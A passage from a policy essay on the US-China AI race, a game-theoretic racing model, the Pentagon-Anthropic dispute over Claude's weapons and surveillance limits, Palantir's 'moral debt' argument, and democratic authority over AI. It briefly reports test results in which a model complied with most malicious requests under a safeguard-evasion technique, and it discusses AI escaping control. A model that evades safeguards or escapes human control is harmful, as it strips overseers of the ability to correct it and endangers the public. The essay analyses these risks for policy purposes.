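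Anthropic thinks such a lead is possible because China is short of chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It says Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, renting restricted ones in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic would gain commercially from a crackdown, but some of the evidence comes from other sources. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying and how much from its own researchers, whom Anthropic calls world-class.

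If much of China's progress comes from copying American models, faster American development won't widen the gap. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls. The Conversation concludes that slowing American development would slow China's too. Chinese developers would probably slow down once they had no stronger model to copy, but by then they would have nearly caught up. If the gap is seven months, a six-month American pause could erase nearly all of it. The analogy is a reason to doubt that regulation would put China far ahead, but it doesn't show that the United States would lose nothing.

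The US government has not always acted as if the lead over China mattered most. It allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nvidia argues that refusing to sell would send customers to Huawei. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but said that the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. Those who agree with him have little reason to sell China chips now. It is also hard for anyone who expects the contest to last for decades to claim that there is no time for safety tests.

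### The security argument against regulation

Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the US government's position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. He traces it partly to companies. In March 2025 comments on the government's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law.

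Individual executives made the same case. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day addressed a full-page newspaper advertisement to him, saying that America must win "the AI War". Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that humans might lose control of superintelligence.

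Abiri also questions the companies' premises, arguing that well-designed rules often speed innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But a carmaker can later make up a few months lost to new emissions standards, whereas even a small delay would matter if a few months could decide a military contest.

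Oversight rules would slow development by different amounts, so it is more useful to assess each one separately. The 30-day testing period that Hassabis proposes would delay a release by at most a month, and during that time training could continue and the government could use the model. Requiring developers to report incidents would cause even less delay, but a long pause could erase the whole lead over China.

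The Trump administration held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, so it can't consistently object to all oversight on the grounds that it slows AI development. To oppose a particular rule, it has to show that the rule would do more harm than it prevents.

Safeguards also protect the lead, because a country that releases powerful models without them makes its enemies stronger too. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people in China, Russia and Iran had used Claude for purposes including cyberattacks and surveillance. It also described five cases in which users could have been working towards biological weapons.

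### A model of the race

Even developers who would all prefer to be careful can end up taking large risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple mathematical model. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is small, a team gains more from skipping precautions than from skill.

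Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that neither knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that both have chosen the same s. One considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

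se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e).

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is at least 2e. When µ and e are both 1, it is 50 per cent. Both teams would do better if they chose complete safety, since each would still win half the time and no win would end in disaster. But each team can gain by reducing safety a little, so both do, which halves the expected value of the race for each.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. With µ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

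| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

The last row is closest to Anthropic's argument. If the leader is ahead by Δ (delta), the second team can overtake only by reducing its safety to s − Δ. That isn't worth doing if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/e. A bigger lead makes the race safer, as Anthropic claims, but so does less enmity. If chip controls increased both the lead and enmity by 50%, safety would not change.

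Nobody has measured µ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out theft, war and everybody outside the teams. It gives all teams the same chance of being capable, although Sheehan estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. It also assumes a single winner, an assumption Anthropic doesn't make.

A government might cite the table to defend secrecy, since the race in the model is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. But the table covers only knowledge of capability, and the model doesn't let teams check each other's precautions. If they could, they might agree on complete safety, which both prefer.

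### Why the argument may favour cooperation

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises behind such a race give its supporters good reason to cooperate instead. They reason that if the programme would give the United States decisive military power, China would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might wrongly believe it would win a war.

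A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and it would be hardest to control during the rapid progress needed to gain a decisive advantage. Even if it stayed under control, whoever directed it might become too powerful for Congress, courts or voters to restrain, and the race could then destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

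Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

Whether a government gains by breaking an agreement depends on how much it wants sole control of superintelligence. Suppose it values the present balance of power at 1, sole control at 1.5, and a catastrophe (war or loss of control) at 0. It then gains only if the chance of catastrophe is less than a third. If it values sole control at 4, it gains at any risk below 75 per cent. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly seek security, so their argument is weaker for a government that wants to dominate others.

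They are also too optimistic about checking compliance, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026, the same companies train frontier models and serve ordinary customers, often on the same kinds of chips. Inspectors would have to tell one use of a data centre from another, which is much harder than finding a missile silo.

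### What the two governments have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance.

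After the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

So China will agree to something, but none of this limits development. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. But Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. No one has tested whether China would accept limits, and in his speech to the UN, Trump ruled out the kind of agreement that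 would test it.

In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, China had shown little interest in safety talks, and that only compelling evidence of danger to every country might change this. The incidents of 2026 do not amount to such evidence, but they have given both governments a shared problem. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be one reason to use the new channel.

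Anthropic thinks talks with China will go best when America is far ahead. But the history of nuclear weapons suggests that a country that is behind may refuse an agreement that would keep it there. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two countries agreed to their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

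### Spending a lead on safety

Defenders of racing can reply that no law binds both the United States and China, so a country needs a lead before it can slow down for safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States is two years ahead, perhaps it can spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries are level, each has to worry that the other will build something unsafe or use AI to dominate it.

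There is some evidence that Chinese developers would be less careful if they took the lead. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The tests used a 2025 model and measured resistance to misuse, not whether humans could keep control of the model. Still, the results are a reason to worry about a pause that only American developers observe.

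This reply justifies a lead only if developers use it for safety. Trump's version fails because a lead that developers may never use that way doesn't make anyone safer from their own models. Anthropic's *2028* also doesn't propose how many months of the lead developers should use for safety. With a seven-month lead, they could not safely use six. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The present gap is too small for the United States to slow down that much alone, and he accepts that global pacing requires China's cooperation.

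### Testing a claim that rests on secrets

Much of the evidence about a race is secret, and governments have been wrong about races before. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, a claim voters could not check. By late 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, compared with hundreds in earlier forecasts.

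Legislators therefore need to see the evidence behind the claim. Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, but their staff need security clearances. A small committee with cleared technical staff should regularly receive an official estimate of the gap in months, with separate figures for cyberattack, biology and military planning. The estimate should include the analysts' methods and any dissent. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a similar body for nuclear secrets from 1946 to 1977, but it came to promote the industry it oversaw. To avoid this, Congress should reserve some seats for members with no responsibility for promoting AI.

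A developer that asks for lighter rules because of China should also have to show that Chinese spies can't easily steal its models. None of the policies Anthropic recommends in *2028* would require this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides a usable scale of five security levels, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A regulator could forbid training above a set capability until the developer reached a given security level, and have government testers try to break in. Developers should also have to report thefts and distillation attacks to the committee, including those that embarrass them.

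Officials have good reasons to keep model weights, details of software flaws and intelligence sources secret, but much weaker reasons to hide safety incidents, summaries of test results or the fact that they have waived a rule. Triolo points out that the incident channel with China will work only if each government first requires its own companies to report serious incidents, so secrecy at home would weaken it. Employees should be free to take classified concerns to the committee without their employer's permission.

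Any official who waives a safety rule for national security reasons should have to state how many months the rule would take off America's lead over China, and what evidence supports that figure. The waiver should expire after six months unless the official justifies it again to the committee. The government should publish the estimate within two years, removing only what would expose its sources, so that voters can compare it with what happened.

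## The claim that technology companies owe a duty to the nation

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that technology companies owe a duty to the nation, a claim that, unlike the security argument, does not depend on forecasts about China or the value of a lead in AI. Karp is chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and businesses, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a list of 22 points from their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*. The first point is that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the United States for enabling it to grow, and that its best engineers are therefore obliged to help defend the nation.

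The book's history is largely sound. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) summary in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, the American software industry grew out of a partnership with government that its leaders tend to forget. The Pentagon's research agency paid for ARPANET, which developed into the internet, and a federal grant supported the Stanford project that led to Google. Karp and Zamiska complain that the engineers who inherited this legacy went on to build apps.

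A debt depends on what the debtor has already received. If China agreed to limits that inspectors could verify, the security argument would lose much of its force, but companies would still owe any debt they had. A developer that had received nothing from the United States would owe it nothing, however useful its models might be to the Pentagon.

Palantir mixes the debt that technology companies owe the nation with other reasons. It warns that adversaries will build AI weapons regardless, which is a claim about the race. It also says that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, "we should build it", which appeals to what a country owes the people it sends into danger. That principle is attractive, but it applies to engineers no more than to other citizens.

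Technology companies' debt to the nation is a reason to help defend the country, but not to build AI faster or leave it to fewer companies. If the public asked developers to slow down, slowing down would be a way to honor the debt. Even the claim that companies owe military help in particular needs a further argument, and philosophers have tried two main kinds.

### Gratitude

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, imagines the laws of Athens telling him that he owes them his birth, upbringing and education, and so may not harm them by escaping. A. D. M. Walker gives a modern version of this argument in *Political Obligation and the Argument from Gratitude* (1988). He argues that citizens who have benefited from the state should not act against its interests, because doing so would show a lack of goodwill towards a benefactor.

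In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons argues that a benefactor is owed gratitude only for a benefit that took special effort or sacrifice and was given intentionally and for the right sort of reason. The recipient must also want the benefit. Public research funding meets these conditions unevenly. The Pentagon paid for ARPANET largely so that researchers it funded could share expensive computers, and it achieved that aim. The fortunes that companies later made from the internet were a by-product. Federal spending on universities and basic science gives a stronger case for gratitude, because legislators partly meant it to help American industry.

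A benefactor who is owed gratitude doesn't get to choose what form it takes. A surgeon who saves your life without charge can expect thanks, and perhaps your help in an emergency, but can't tell you which job to take. The duty Walker describes is also mainly a duty not to do harm, so a developer would hardly violate it by declining to build an American weapon, though sabotaging one would be a violation.

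### Fair play and unrequested benefits

H. L. A. Hart proposed a firmer basis in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, anyone who has benefited from their restraint owes them the same restraint. In *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), Rawls added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. Someone who rides a bus without paying treats the other passengers unfairly, even if the bus would have run anyway. This duty doesn't require anyone to have acted out of kindness, so the Pentagon's motives for funding ARPANET don't matter here.

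Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this would let people impose debts on each other. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system, and each spends a day running it, playing records and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't give you something you never asked for and then demand something in return.

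Simmons accepts part of this objection. He distinguishes between receiving a benefit and accepting it. People accept a benefit if they try to get it, or if they take it knowingly and willingly, believing it is worth the burdens that come with it. Most citizens merely receive national defence, since they could avoid it only by emigrating. He concludes that fair play gives few citizens a duty to obey the state.

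The objection that people owe nothing for benefits they did not ask for is a much stronger defence for citizens than for companies. A company asks for many of the benefits it receives when it chooses where to incorporate, applies for patents and research grants, and sues in public courts. Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. George Klosko argues in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that people owe a fair share towards goods that are indispensable to an acceptable life, such as national defence, even if they never chose to accept them.

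So Palantir has a good answer to Nozick. But fair play requires each participant to do only their share under the rules that the others follow. In normal times, those rules require American companies to pay taxes and obey the law, but don't require them to build weapons. Palantir's proposal of universal national service, under which everyone would share the risk and cost of war, fits fair play better than Palantir's opening point does. But it would require a law, and it would apply to shop assistants as well as engineers.

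### Who owes what, and to whom

A company can owe such a debt because, although it may not feel gratitude, it can take part in a scheme and keep or break its rules. The claim is harder to apply to individual engineers, many of whom grew up in countries such as India, China or Britain, where taxpayers paid for their schooling. If education creates a duty to defend the country that provided it, these engineers have duties to several countries, which may conflict. Karp himself earned his doctorate in Frankfurt and says he spent most of his adult life in Germany, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, so his premise presumably implies that he owes Germany something too.

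Technology companies owe this debt to citizens, who paid for the benefits over many decades, under presidents of both parties. The government in office can collect it for them, as it collects taxes, but only lawfully and for public purposes. Mass surveillance is therefore an especially strange form of repayment, because the government would be watching the people the companies owe.

Executives may reply that their companies already meet any duty to the nation by paying taxes. This is a good reply for a profitable company, since fair play requires only that it follow the rules. It is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are losing money and so owe little or no tax on profits, although their employees pay tax on their wages. Congress can also attach conditions when it grants a benefit. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, for example, companies and universities may keep the patents on inventions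 from federally funded research, but the government gets a free licence to use them. Where Congress attached no conditions, officials have a weak case for imposing them decades later.

Selling software to the government at a profit is also an odd way to repay a debt to the nation. In 2025, Palantir received a $30 million no-bid contract for software that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Soldiers are paid too, but they accept dangers that their pay doesn't compensate them for. Palantir's argument would be more convincing if the company offered the Pentagon its software at cost.

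### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

Anthropic was already doing much of what Palantir asks. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the two sides' relationship broke down over those limits, drawing on their emails, memoranda and public statements.

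In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake could have such grave consequences, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

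Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's main reason concerned authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders first. Judge Rita Lin later observed that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

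Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that he could not "in good conscience" agree. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He accused the company of selfishly putting American lives at risk. About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence, and promised a move to a "more patriotic service".

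The Pentagon gave its official reasons in a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned this claim, and undisputed evidence in the records of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Two days after the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

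Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either limit. A commander can't run an operation while waiting for a supplier's permission. This is a good reason to reject the arrangement or buy from another supplier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was planning sabotage.

### OpenAI's agreement

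OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and letting AI direct autonomous weapons. To enforce those limits, it relied on the contract's references to existing law and Pentagon policy, and on safety software it would run itself. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans.

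In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He headed a rival that had just lost the business, so his word is not strong evidence. But he had a point about the contract, because a limit that only repeats existing law doesn't restrict practices the law permits. OpenAI's approach does let elected lawmakers tighten or loosen the limits by changing the law. If its safety software works as described, OpenAI can also block requests as they arrive, which Anthropic's monitoring of its government models couldn't do.

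### What the courts decided

The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, and courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the older statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had done so without first giving the company a hearing. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

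On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also disagreed with Lin's account of the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work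 for it, but not from the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, reports Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A government lawyer said the Pentagon meant to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

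Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic owed the country its help. The government based its case in court on risk, while Trump and Hegseth appealed to duty in public. The accusation of betrayal makes sense only if Anthropic owed the country loyalty.

### Refusing in the nation's name

Anthropic turned down a contract term rather than disobeying an order, and even some of the government's supporters think companies may do that. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sides with the Pentagon, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product on which missions depend. This is a reasonable worry about reliability, but it would apply equally to a foreign supplier with no duty to America.

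A duty to the nation can require refusing the government. American officers swear to support the Constitution, not the president, and must disobey plainly illegal orders. But that example covers only illegal acts, and the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses. Whether a company that cares about its country should refuse lawful uses depends on its reasons, and one of Anthropic's two reasons is stronger than the other.

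Anthropic's reason for refusing autonomous weapons fits Palantir's example of the Marine. An engineer who knows that a rifle misfires should say so and decline to supply it for combat, however much the Marine wants it. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how it trained Claude, although the Pentagon can test the model. Anthropic's reason for refusing surveillance is a political judgement that the law is out of date. Many people share that judgement, but building a model gives a company no special authority to make it for everyone. The judgement can justify Anthropic's refusal to take part, but it doesn't entitle Anthropic to decide whether the government may do the work with someone else's model.

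A refusal also matters more when there are fewer suppliers. After employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI programme, and Palantir took over the work. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that Maven later supplied data for numerous airstrikes in the war against Iran, so Google's refusal didn't deprive the military of the technology. Hegseth likewise said he had many other suppliers, which makes it hard to call Anthropic's refusal a veto. If only one company could build the most capable models, its refusal would be much closer to a veto. Anyone who wants to concentrate AI in very few companies therefore has to accept more public control over how those companies serve the state and when they may refuse.

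### Public direction for a public debt

If the industry owes the public a duty, the public should decide how the industry fulfils it. The public needs to do this through law, because neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive can decide on its behalf. Palantir can't cite that duty to justify military contracts and then treat taxes, safety rules or limits on surveillance as intrusions.

Oversight should begin with procurement. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon AI contract. Congress should set such terms by statute and require suppliers to declare any limits before they bid. The Pentagon could then reject a bid over its limits, with no penalty to the supplier beyond losing the contract.

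The Pentagon should have to show deception or a specific technical means of interference before it can exclude a company from other firms' military work. The appeals court's reading of the law requires much less. National Law Review warns that it could cover any supplier that can push software updates or cut off a customer for not paying. It might also cover OpenAI's safety software. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the word "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, and Congress could write that limit into the law.

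The Pentagon should also have to finish its assessment before it announces a penalty. Hegseth signed the formal determination four days after announcing the penalty. Seventeen former national security officials called that sequence a sign of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

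Congress should decide when a weapon may select and attack people without human approval, and whether government agencies may use AI to profile Americans with personal data bought without a warrant. Anthropic tried to settle these questions by contract. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change that policy itself. Agencies have already bought Americans' personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into profiles of millions of people. Until Congress acts, a contract for "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon's own lawyers.

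Someone also has to check that the military keeps to the limits. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it couldn't verify compliance with its own terms. Its government models record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. An inspector general with cleared technical staff could examine the scores and the prompts, and report violations to the armed services and intelligence committees. The same staff should test new models for undisclosed restrictions, which would address the Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour better than a supplier's assurances can.

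The law should let a company decline military work without losing its civilian customers, as long as the company states its limits openly, never disables a system in use, and gives the Pentagon time to find a replacement. If the government can show that no other supplier can meet its needs, it can invoke the Defense Production Act, but it should have to give Congress written reasons and let a court review them before overriding a safety limit. Engineers who refuse to work on a weapon should be able to transfer to other work without losing pay, and should be free to report unlawful uses to the inspector general.

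## Democratic process as a source of authority

Several company heads say the public should direct their industry through law. Unlike appeals to prosperity or security, this appeal to democracy concerns who may decide, not how well things will turn out. It therefore doesn't favour any particular pace of development. A legislature could vote to subsidise frontier AI or to ban it.

People appeal to democracy to support at least three claims about AI. One is that elected governments, not companies, should make the most important decisions. Another is that the public has accepted whatever the law does not forbid. A third is that consulting the public gives developers a mandate. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the other two.

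### What OpenAI's principle commits it to

Altman put "democratization" first among OpenAI's principles of April 2026 and promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He used the word to mean both that everyone can use AI and that key decisions about it follow "democratic processes" and "egalitarian principles" and are "not just made by AI labs". Access does not bring control, since someone with a free account chooses what to ask ChatGPT but has no say in whether OpenAI trains its successor.

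The word "just" leaves laboratories a share of the key decisions, but the principle does not specify which ones. Altman was more definite about one decision in July, when Axios reported that he wanted government, not any one company, to control the tools for pacing AI and decide whether to use them.

A developer that holds this view has to obey decisions it dislikes, including a decision to slow down, and give public bodies the information they need to decide. It can't use the principle to defend what it does before a government acts, because until then the developer is the one deciding. OpenAI could reply that someone has to decide in the meantime, and that nobody has voted for stopping either. That is true, but OpenAI's interim decisions still need some other justification.

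The same test applies to officials. An appointed defence secretary such as Hegseth has only part of an elected legislature's authority when acting without clear instructions from Congress.

### Why a vote would settle anything

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the people affected by an AI system, rather than ethics experts, should choose the values it follows. They divide the possible answers into instrumental ones (democracy produces better decisions) and non-instrumental ones (deciding without the people affected is wrong even if the decision is good).

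One instrumental argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that each of 101 voters independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two policies. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 voters, more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter has a 45 per cent chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 16 per cent of the time, and a larger electorate will do worse.

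Voters also rarely judge independently, and AI may make them less independent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or issue in the November elections. Voters who consult the same few models may make the same mistakes, and the companies that run those models are the ones voters are deciding about.

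Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could also use the theorem. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question on which experts should do better than the public. How much danger to accept for the sake of faster research is a question of values, which expertise in biology doesn't settle. This supports the kind of hybrid Steingrüber and Baum favour, in which experts and the public both contribute to the decision.

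The main non-instrumental argument for democratic authority is that people are one another's equals. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that when people disagree about how to run their common affairs, giving everyone an equal say shows publicly that their interests matter equally. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to rule by experts with the question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By this reasoning, a developer could be right about every risk and still lack the authority to decide for others.

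Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising non-instrumental argument concerns coercion. In one of their examples, your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values it was given. Nobody has coerced you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself, but if everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who chose its values may have coerced you. Access to several differently trained AI systems could therefore prevent much of the coercion without a vote, so a developer with few rivals needs more democratic authority than one whose customers can leave. But being able to switch products protects only users, not people harmed by an engineered pathogen or by a model that breaks into their hospital's computers.

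Philip Pettit goes further in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes, because he could do so at any time. Pettit calls this domination. It exists wherever someone has arbitrary power, meaning that they can interfere with people and nothing forces them to do so in line with those people's interests. On this view, a developer's good intentions are not enough to prevent domination. Altman promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", which would let people learn about a change but not prevent it.

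Governments can dominate people too, so Pettit wants citizens to be able to contest particular decisions as well as vote. Amodei reaches a similar position in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He doubts that AI can safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies.

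This leaves open who should have a vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. That result is strange for most laws, but less so for a technology that might kill everyone. The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to the people a law binds, which would exclude Kenyans, for example, from decisions about licensing American developers. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey offer a more workable version of the all-affected principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Kenyans would then have a claim to be heard on catastrophic risk but not on the water supply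 of a data centre in Ohio.

### When the law says nothing

An activity can be legal without the people it affects having agreed to it. For decades, no law stopped manufacturers from putting lead in petrol, but that did not show that parents had accepted the harm to their children. A developer can point out that Congress has had years to restrict frontier AI and has mostly chosen not to. The Pentagon similarly treated the law as the only limit that mattered when it demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude. Both positions draw on the sound principle that the state may punish people only for what the law forbids, but freedom from punishment does not establish public agreement.

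Silence can express consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons describes a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be at a different time, and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed. Simmons thinks their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it, have a reasonable time to answer, and can object easily and without serious consequences.

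Congress's silence on AI meets few of these conditions. Nobody has asked the public to approve the current pace of AI development, and a majority that objected might not be able to change the law. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. If he is right, 41 senators can keep Congress from acting even if the other 59 want it to.

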